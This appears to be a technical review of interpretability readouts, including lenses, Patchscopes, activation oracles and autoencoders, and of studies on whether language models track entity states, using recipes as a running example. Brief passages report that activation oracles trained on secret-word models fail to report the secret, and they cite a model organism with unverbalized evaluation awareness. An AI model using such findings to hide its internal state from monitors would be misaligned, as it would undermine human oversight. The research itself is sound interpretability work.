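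The J-lens did best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and large for prompts involving other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. The tuned lens came last, and found almost none of the hidden words in the associations and rhymes. On one prompt whose answer is "red", the J-lens's top word was "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments at earlier layers. The tuned lens already gave "red" at layer 38, on a scale where 100 is the last layer.

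In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the next token comes almost entirely from $b_\ell$, the term that doesn't depend on the activation. A linear probe does the same when it stores the base rate in its bias. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a point in its favour.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions the lens identifies. When they swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8". Swaps like this produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked much less often.

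The readout test measures how often a lens lists "spider" when a task requires the concept of a spider, but not how often it lists "spider" when no spider is involved. This false alarm rate matters just as much for detecting ingredients.

### Words the model holds in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes close behind. The readout switched to the end of "crookedly", which the model was about to write, only in the last few layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

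The concept almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. When the model was told to ignore the concept, its level was above zero but well below the level when the model was told to think about it. Two other conditions are more relevant to recipes. When the prompt merely named the concept, it appeared in most trials, almost as often as when the model was asked to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept gave similar results to merely naming it. A lens might therefore rank "sugar" highly after "Do not add any sugar", which would correctly show that the text mentions sugar but would be wrong as a sign that the recipe contains it.

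Gurnee and colleagues also measured how many items the lens can show at once. They gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any layer where the lens gives meaningful results.

In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any comma, regardless of the list's length. Only one or two were present at a single layer. This resembles the slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found for characters, which also favoured the most recent characters.

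With words from one category, by contrast, nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not read yet, were in the top 25 after the first few. After only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was focusing on the category and not recalling every item. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words.

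Because flour, sugar, salt and yeast are all baking ingredients, the lens could also rank "butter" as highly as "sugar" at the end of the list, even if the recipe contains no butter. A researcher who treated the top 25 words as a list of the ingredients would then report some that aren't in the recipe. A sensible control is to replace the sugar with another baking ingredient and see whether the rank of "sugar" falls. If the rank stays the same, it reflects baking in general. The ingredients could also disappear from the readout after a few sentences about tins, trays and ovens, though attention could still retrieve them from earlier tokens.

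### What a list of words leaves out

A brief search found no published experiment that applies a lens to the ingredients of a recipe. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing* (2025) does not use a lens; its "state probing" consists of asking models questions about Japanese recipes and scoring their written answers.

A closer parallel is *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which uses lenses to test whether an object's name appears among the ten most likely tokens in models that handle both text and images. The name rarely appeared at what the paper calls the insertion layer. For one model, SenseNova-U1, the logit lens and the J-lens produced the object's name on most questions when applied at the best later token, usually one from the chat format. Reading position therefore matters for lenses as it does for probes, although taking the best of several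 tokens also gives a lens several chances to succeed.

The J-lens can miss an ingredient even at the right token if the model doesn't hold it in a form it can readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose lines all break at about the same width. The model continued them with line breaks in roughly the right place, so its activations must have carried information about line length. But no number appeared in the readout, and changing the activation along the directions for numbers did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty tokens. It answered "46", and swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65".

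A model could use the sugar in a recipe to predict that the crust will brown quickly without "sugar" ever ranking highly in the readout. Asking it beforehand to list the ingredients might bring the word into the readout, but the readout would then depend on the question as well as the recipe. A trained probe has an advantage here because it can use any direction in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few J-lens directions accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance of the vectors that represent various concepts.

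In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content and the averaged Jacobian fails to read it. A low rank for "sugar" at layer 10 is therefore no evidence that the layer lacks a representation of sugar.

Even a perfect readout of the recipe with two bowls would be a list such as "flour, sugar, salt, yeast, bowl, blue, red", which is the same whichever bowl the sugar is in. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and suspect that models add some structure to these concepts that the lens can't show. If the lens ranked "sugar" above "flour" at the last token of a question about the red bowl, it would reveal the answer but not how the model had linked sugar to the red bowl.

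### Soy sauce and other long names

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it has none for "soy sauce", which is two tokens. At best, the researcher will see "soy" and "sauce" as separate entries and work out that they belong together. A model may overwrite the pieces of a name once it has combined them, and then both entries may be missing.

To cover longer names, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and computed the average activation at the last token, $\mu_w$. The word's direction is

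$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what the passages have in common, and the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

On 126 questions that required an unstated word of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token words but much worse as the words got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. For example, it ranked "photosynthesis" near the top where the J-lens showed only "phot". Swapping the directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven also changed the model's answer from "Russian" to "German" on a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer.

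The template lens uses the kind of labels that the J-lens avoids, because each passage has a known next word. The direction $t_w$ is the one that a standard linear classifier would use to separate passages for $w$ from the rest. Like the tuned lens, the template lens can also skip ahead to the answer, and a few words rank highly in many unrelated texts. To detect "soy sauce", a user first has to add it to the list and run a few hundred passages for it.

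Gurnee and colleagues used an *oracle lens* to try to remove the need for a list. They trained one model to turn any phrase into a template direction, and another to propose phrases whose directions together reconstruct an activation. For Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling. In a story about blackmail, the phrases included "expose his affair and". A phrase could in principle also state that the sugar is in the red bowl, but the researchers did not test whether such statements are correct.

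### The outside review

The reviewer finds the evidence for a shared set of directions convincing and expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but is much more cautious about using it for detection. The reviewer predicts that the lens will miss important things and produce many false positives, because many concepts have no token of their own and averaging over ordinary text gives only noisy directions.

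With two colleagues, the reviewer also fitted a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. That is probably enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten already beat the older lenses. On new versions of the six tests, the results were mixed:

- The tests with other languages and misspellings worked.
- Scores for word associations were low. The reviewer still counts this as a success because the test accepted only one answer per question and related words ranked highly.
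- For two-step questions, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the unstated step, so the test didn't show that the model used that step.
- Rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is weaker.

The review still says that the core claims replicated, but that judgement also covers other experiments, such as those on holding concepts in mind. The failures are a reason for anyone looking for ingredients in a smaller open model to test the lens on items the model demonstrably uses before trusting a negative result. Neuronpedia, a website with interpretability research tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

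The review also found that some Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean", are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary and appear in the readout for ambiguous sentences. The ingredients a lens can show therefore depend on the tokenizer. Soy sauce is two words in English but one two-character word in Chinese (酱油), so a model with many Chinese tokens might have a direction for it.

### Letting a model describe the activation

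A readout that returns sentences can avoid the limits of single tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to produce these sentences. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes the method as patching activations into explanatory prompts, with no training. For example, a researcher could save the activation at "sauce" in a recipe with soy sauce. She would then prompt the model with "The name of this ingredient is x", replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue.

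This is activation patching with a different purpose, and its output can be any length. But the model will write something whatever the activation contains. If the activation carries only "sauce", the model may still write "soy sauce" because that phrase is common. Repeating the procedure with an activation from a recipe with fish sauce would show whether the answer depends on the activation.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They train a copy of the model under study on many pairs of activations and questions. A user can then ask questions such as "Which ingredients has the text mentioned?" The oracle needs labelled answers for training, but not for each new item.

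*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use one model to turn an activation $h$ into a text description and another to turn the description back into an activation $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible, without needing labels for what $h$ contains. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction.

But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the two models learn together, so the first can insert false details that the second learns to use. In a made-up example, the word "honey" could signal that an ingredient was second in the list, even if the recipe has no honey. The oracle lens reduces this risk by freezing the second model before training the first. Neuronpedia reports that an autoencoder for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters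 worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but its team couldn't reproduce more complex results such as the planning of rhymes.

### An oracle that can't report one word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can make an oracle fail on a particular concept. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model must not say its secret word. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Some copies gave helpful hints, while others learned to refuse.

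They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from these copies. An oracle trained on a model with the secret word "leaf" was, unexpectedly, worse at finding "leaf". The table gives the results for models that give hints and were trained only on the game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
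| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The problem depended on the word rather than the model under study. When one model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the reverse.

Even when the oracle didn't output the secret word, linear probes on its own activations identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word rose again. The failure therefore seems to occur when the oracle turns its internal representation into an answer.

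The oracle for the original model provides more convincing evidence than the probes. It named the exact word 94% of the time, even though it had never been trained on any of the copies. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their separate probes on the models under study, which were almost perfect, may have detected which copy of Qwen an activation came from, since the training and test data included activations from the same copies.

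The experiment covers five words and one family of oracles, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints. But it suggests a problem for tests like Agarwal's, in which a model learned to avoid garlic, butter and three other ingredients. An oracle trained on that model's activations might fail on exactly those ingredients, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented them.

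### Choosing between the readouts

Direct comparisons of lenses and oracles are rare. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes one, on a task that doesn't involve entities. It used both methods to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a certain marker. On one set of prompts, the J-lens reached an AUROC of 0.821 and the activation oracle 0.562. The lens's score depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ranked words. Its median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.717 with an extended word list and 0.531 with Anthropic's method. A lens for sugar might also do better with "sweet" and "syrup" on the list, but those words would raise the risk of false alarms from text about honey.

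A readout can return a number instead of words. *CountScope*, which Hasani, Izadi and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, reads a running count of the items a model has processed. In a recipe, it might show that the model has reached the fourth ingredient, but not that the ingredient is yeast. Researchers could use the count to check a decoder that numbers the ingredients, because the two should agree.

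| Readout | What it needs | What it returns | What it could miss in a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | Labelled recipes for each ingredient | Probability that the ingredient is present | Any ingredient without labels |
| Logit lens | Only the model | Ranked tokens | Early and middle layers, long names, bindings |
| Tuned lens | Ordinary text | Ranked tokens | Ingredients other than the likely next word |
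| J-lens | 10 to 1,000 ordinary prompts | Ranked tokens | Early layers, long names, bindings, facts not ready for speech |
| Template lens | A word list and passages for each word | Ranked words | Ingredients not on the list, bindings |
| Patchscopes | A suitable prompt | Free text | Anything the model can't put into words from one activation |
| Activation oracle | A trained copy of the model | Answers to questions | Concepts that its training taught it not to report |
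| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained models | A description | Details that hardly affect the reconstruction |
| CountScope | A text with items to count | A number | Which items they are |

Of these, only the trained probe comes with an error rate for the ingredient being detected. To measure how often a lens or an oracle wrongly indicates sugar, a researcher still has to label some recipes. A few hundred are enough for a test, and the researcher can use the same recipes to test every readout in the table.

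## Whether models keep a running inventory as items are added, changed and removed

A cook who reads "Bake for thirty minutes" knows that the flour goes into the oven, although the sentence names no ingredient. A model could get this right by keeping a running inventory, which is a record of every item and its current state, updated after each sentence. Or it could leave the facts where the text states them and combine them only when the next word depends on them. Both methods can produce the same answers, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine activations or find mistakes that only one method would cause.

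### Ingredients that a step does not name

*Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (Bosselut et al., 2017) presents a tracking task in which a model has to select the ingredients involved in each step of a recipe and predict how the step changes them. The paper's network has a built-in memory for entities, so it keeps an inventory by design.

Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, tested transformers on finding the ingredients and compared them with simple rules. One rule looks for the ingredient's name in the step. Another assumes that an ingredient takes part in every step from the first one that names it. A made-up recipe shows how these rules do on flour:

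| Step | Is flour involved? | Name in this step | Named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the flour and the sugar. | yes | yes | yes |
| Melt the butter in a pan. | no | no | yes |
| Pour it over the dry ingredients. | yes | no | yes |
| Bake for thirty minutes. | yes | no | yes |

The rule in the last column correctly marks flour as present in every mixture without tracking the recipe, and is wrong only at the butter step. Gupta and Durrett report recall separately for ingredients that a step names and ingredients already in a mixture. High recall on mixtures is little evidence of tracking unless the model also correctly marks flour as absent from steps that don't involve it. When the transformers received the ingredient only after processing the recipe, they captured little beyond whether it was present or absent.

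Later work such as *Entity Tracking via Effective Use of Multi-Task Learning Model and Mention-guided Decoding* (2022) uses 866 recipes from the same dataset and scores each ingredient's changes of location. All these studies train a network for the task and score its answers. Bosselut and colleagues also examined their network's internal representations, but that network was designed to track ingredients, so its representations reveal little about a general language model.

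Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata (2025), in *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation*, tested general models on Japanese recipes from television cooking programmes. For 100 recipes, two annotators listed every food item that exists after each step. If $W_t$ is the list before a step, and the step turns the items $U$ into the items $V$, the new list is

$$W_{t+1} = (W_t \setminus U) \cup V.$$

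Mixing flour and sugar, for example, takes both off the list and adds "flour and sugar mixture". This is a running inventory, written out by people. The models never saw these lists in full, and had to answer three kinds of question:

- Which step number is missing from an instruction such as "add the sauce from step _"?
- Is a given ingredient still in its original state after a given step?
- Which of the food items present after a given step contain a given ingredient?

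| Model | Missing step number | Still in original state | Items that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.8% | 50.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.4% | 61.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, with a photo of the dish | 88.3% | 66.2% | 88.6% |
| The same, trained on 60 annotated recipes | 91.9% | 94.5% | 89.2% |

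Training on the annotated lists helped the larger models a lot with the first two questions. On the third, which is closest to keeping an inventory, no model improved significantly and several got worse. Even that question is easier than it seems, because the prompt lists the food items and the model only has to choose among them.

Toyooka and colleagues conclude that models have trouble when a recipe discards or divides an ingredient. Two mistakes by the best model illustrate this. In one recipe, the cook discards the frying oil and makes a sauce in the same pan, and the model answers that the sauce contains oil. That answer may be defensible, since a little oil stays in the pan. In the other, the cook sets aside some marinade and puts fish in the rest, and the model answers that the leftover marinade contains soy sauce but the fish does not. The study scored only answers, so the mistakes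 could arise while the model processes the recipe or when it responds to the question.

### Beakers and a chest

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made the first strong claim that language models keep an inventory in their activations, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied BART and T5, older models in which an encoder processes the whole text before a decoder writes the continuation. Attention in these encoders runs in both directions, so the activation at the first mention of a beaker can reflect that someone emptied it five sentences later. This is impossible in the models that earlier sections described.

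The texts came from two sources, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text gives the initial contents of several beakers, followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour and mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player does things like open chests and pick up keys. Li and colleagues trained the models to continue such texts, froze the encoder, and trained linear probes to recover the current situation. For a beaker, the probe averaged the activations over the words that first described it, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", then selected the best match among descriptions of every possible content. For an object in TextWorld, it averaged over all mentions, and it could output "unknown" because the player may not have opened the chest yet.

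The table gives the share of beakers or objects for which every fact was right, and the share of texts for which the entire situation was right.

| Source of the prediction | Beakers | All beakers in a text | TextWorld objects | Entire TextWorld situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
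| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

Kim and Schuster objected to the beaker result because the probe almost always failed when a beaker's contents depended on both its initial state and later changes. The second column shows that the probe did detect some changes, because assuming that nothing changed never gets all the beakers right. But the probe may have succeeded mainly on texts in which every beaker that changed ended up empty.

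Where the information was located also differed between the two sources. A beaker's state was readable at its own description, especially at the colour word, but hardly at all at the descriptions of other beakers. In TextWorld, the probe on T5 got 93.2% of objects right when it read the mentions of a different, randomly chosen object, compared with 94.6% when it read the mentions of the object itself. A probe at "key" could therefore probably detect whether the chest was open. Reading at an object's last mention also worked better than reading at its first.

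To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues took two texts with the same initial description, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. They replaced the first text's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. Neither text drained both beakers, but the combined activations represented both as empty. T5's next instruction was then consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

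This is good evidence that the models use information about which beakers are empty. It doesn't show that they use information about contents that result from several changes, because a single instruction to drain a beaker can establish that it is empty.

In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) replied that the models' predictions lead to a different conclusion from the probes. In their evaluation, the models seemed either not to capture the state of the world or not to use it. A test of predictions can't tell which, but the edited beakers are evidence that the models use the state at least sometimes.

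Toshniwal and colleagues then trained the models to state the current situation as well as continue the text, so a researcher could ask for the situation in words instead of using a probe. This significantly improved both the tracking and the generated text, which suggests that the models could learn more about the beakers than predicting the next instruction had taught them. The improvement doesn't show how much they had learned before the change.

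### Where everything is, or what is in this box

Unlike BART and T5, current models can't revise an early token, so they would have to keep an inventory at a later one. Tang and colleagues looked for it with three sets of linear probes, using texts from the box task such as this shortened one:

> The peach is in Box 1, the jar and the clock are in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 1 contains the

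They took the activation at the last word, "the", and trained a separate probe of each kind for each of 100 objects.

| Object | Global probe: where is it? | Local probe: is it in the queried box? | Mention probe: does the text name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| Clock | Box 2 | no | yes |
| Jar | nowhere | no | yes |
| Guitar | nowhere | no | no |

If the model keeps an inventory of all seven boxes, the global probes should succeed whichever box the question is about. If it gathers only the information needed to answer the question, only the local probes should succeed. Most of the 100 objects don't appear in a given text, so Tang and colleagues scored the probes only on the objects that do.

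In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes were also highly accurate. The activation therefore contains information about which objects appear in the text and which are in the queried box, but apparently not about where the other objects are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The global probes' score is close to what knowledge of a single box would give. Suppose the objects are spread evenly over the seven boxes and none has left. A probe that had perfect information about the queried box and guessed among the other six would be right for

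$$\frac{1}{7} + \frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

of the objects.

The local probes' score is less impressive than it looks. Tang and colleagues give chance as 0.5, but a probe that always output "no" would score about 0.86, because only about one in seven mentioned objects is in the queried box. Recall and precision are better evidence. The local probes identified 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified as being there were. A box holds at most three of the 100 objects, so an object picked at random would be in it no more than 3% of the time.

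Tang and colleagues conclude that the model assembles a box's contents when the question names the box. They also tested whether the model then applies the operations one by one across its layers. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should reach their best performance in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. They found no such order, so the model seems to process the operations in parallel.

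### What the global probes cannot exclude

A probe at one token can't rule out an inventory stored at another. Tang and colleagues also tried probes at the other words of the question and at the full stop after the last operation, and those at "the" gave the best results. They also trained probes at the box number in each operation to detect what that box now contained. For CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of their detections were correct. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

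Those activations came only from the last layer, however, where the model is about to predict the next word and may no longer hold much else. The middle layers could hold an updated record of a box at the box's number, and that record could be gone by the last layer. The probes also look for fixed box numbers, so they might miss a record that uses a context-dependent code, like Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours".

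The models also did the task poorly. When one operation had affected the queried box, and the box was not empty, CodeLlama-13B listed its contents exactly right only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% right, counting empty boxes too, but 91.3% when the prompt included two solved examples. Tang and colleagues ran the probes without such examples, so the absence of an inventory is weaker evidence than it would be in a model that usually listed the contents correctly. Running the same probes on Llama with the two examples would be more informative.

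Even if the result holds for all these cases, attention can still retrieve the clock's location from the earlier text. The model seems to lack a single activation that sums up the current contents of every box.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

If a model combines the facts only when it reaches the question, it needs a way to leave out objects that an earlier instruction removed. Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama-13B gave each object as the next word, with and without an instruction to remove one of them. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score least. The removed object therefore fell in the ranking, even when the question was about a different box.

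Tang and colleagues suggest that the model attaches a tag to the removed object, and that this tag later suppresses the object. To find the tag, they trained probes to classify each pair of an object and a box as "not there", "there" or "removed". In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2". The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing them at "2" made no difference, so the model relies on the tag at "jar".

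Such a tag would be crude partly because of word order. "Jar" comes before "Box 2", so the tag at "jar" can't depend on which box the instruction names. "Take the sugar out of the blue bowl" has the same order, but "From the blue bowl, take out the sugar" names the bowl first. Comparing these two wordings would show whether a model can make the tag more specific when it has already read the container's name.

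A global tag causes no errors in the standard box task, so Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which it should cause them. In one, Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The pill in Box 0 is then removed, and the model is asked what Box 3 contains. The correct answer is the jar and the pill, but a model that suppresses "pill" everywhere will leave out the pill. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, across 300 texts of each kind, and how often erasing the tag brought it back.

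| Text | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Brought back, 13B | Brought back, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes one of two pills | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removes a hat from a box that it isn't in | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pills are the clearest case. CodeLlama-13B often gives incomplete lists anyway, so some omissions may have had nothing to do with removal. But if this tendency were the main cause, erasing the tag wouldn't have brought the pill back so often. The hat is a weaker test, because a human who read that a hat was put in Box 3, and then read an instruction to remove it from Box 0, might also decide that the writer meant Box 3.

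The account does not fully explain the results for the peach. Llama-3.1-70B almost never left it out, so a later "put" must be able to override the tag in that model. Its 50% repair rate is based on about three texts. In CodeLlama-13B the repair mostly failed, and Tang and colleagues suggest that here the model also has to get the order of the two operations right, which erasing a tag can't fix. The repair rates all come from the best single layer, and the method requires knowing which removal to cancel, so it is more useful for testing the explanation than for correcting the errors.

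The signal at the box number could in principle support a removal that affects only one box, but it weakens as operations accumulate, while the signal at the object stays fairly stable. Tang and colleagues think this weakening may explain why models track entities better when they write out their reasoning, since each written step shortens the stretch of text over which the signal has to last.

### Exchanging the contents of two boxes

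Oh and Demberg studied swaps, which move items between boxes without removing any. In one of their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then gives an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, and asks what Box R contains. Oh and Demberg propose that the model leaves the original box-item pairs unchanged, and that when the question names Box R, the instruction redirects the search from the first pair to the second, where the model retrieves the sock. A model with a running inventory would instead update the contents of both boxes at the instruction.

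To test whether a model works out the boxes' new contents before it is asked about them, researchers copied activations from a text with a different swap, either at the full stop after the instruction or at the colon where the answer begins. Copying at the full stop affected the answer mainly for one box, while copying at the colon affected it for all three. Some information about the swap is therefore present before the question, but not a complete set of new contents.

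Oh and Demberg then searched Gemma-2-9B for the attention heads responsible for choosing the right object. With only 38 of its 672 heads active, the model still chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads, which is about chance for three objects. One group of heads seems to select a place in the text without carrying the object itself. When the researchers copied only this group's attention pattern from a text in which the right answer was in the first pair, the score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a matching test, the score of "egg", an object that occurred only in the text they copied from, rose by just 0.26.

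Similar circuits recovered most of the performance of three other models, though the Llama models depended more on the attention keys than the Gemma models did. These results agree with those of Tang and colleagues, even though the operation, the method and most of the models differ. Oh and Demberg repeated the patching with more boxes and an extra swap that didn't affect the answer. They did not study chains of swaps that build on one another, where redirecting a single search would not be enough.

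### Models that learn to report every state

Transformers can work out the combined effect of a long series of changes if they are trained to. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow objects through repeated rearrangements and output the new order after each one. Some models were trained from scratch, and others started from existing language models.

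Suppose flour, sugar and salt stand in a row, and four instructions exchange places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. A cook would move the jars one step at a time and end with salt, flour, sugar. But the instructions can also be combined before anyone looks at the jars. The first two together turn any row $(x, y, z)$ into $(y, z, x)$, and so do the last two. Doing that twice gives $(z, x, y)$, which is again salt, flour, sugar. If $a_0$ to $a_3$ are the four instructions, this uses the fact that

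$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

Each layer can combine neighbouring groups of instructions, so the number that a model covers doubles with every layer, and five layers are enough for 32.

Probes and patching showed that the trained models used this method or a variant. In the variant, the model first works out whether the total number of exchanges is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the correct order among the rest. The method a model learned varied randomly between training runs, and models with the plain method tended to do better on new sequences. None of the models seemed to update the row one instruction at a time. But in the later layers, the activation after each instruction encoded the current order, so these models have a kind of running record.

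Tang and colleagues think their models behave differently because the box task names the objects. "Remove the jar" identifies what to suppress, whereas "exchange places 2 and 3" affects whatever is there. This can't be the whole explanation, since the instructions in Oh and Demberg's texts don't name the objects either, and the models still did the computation only when they reached the question. Training is a more likely reason. A model trained to output the full order after every instruction has to compute it every time, but a model trained to predict ordinary text rarely needs the contents of every box at once.

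### Stories about tidying a room

Models tracked objects far more accurately than people did in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories. In each story, someone moves up to four objects between places such as a bag, a drawer and a box. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read and 15 to respond. When they had to name an object's final location themselves, they were right 75.3% of the time, with accuracy falling from 87.2% for one object that stayed put to 65.0% for three objects and several moves. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were right nearly every time, even with four objects. Invented words and improbable objects, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points, so they were not relying on where things usually go.

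Drożdż and Heilbron examined only the models' answers, and a model could score well by working out each answer only when it reaches the question. Their questions are also about where an object is, not what a place contains. In the examples they print, the last sentence that moves the object also gives its destination. After "She moved the bookmark from the bag to the drawer", a model can find the bookmark from its latest move alone. Asking what the drawer contains would be harder, because the model would have to identify every object put in and leave out those later removed.
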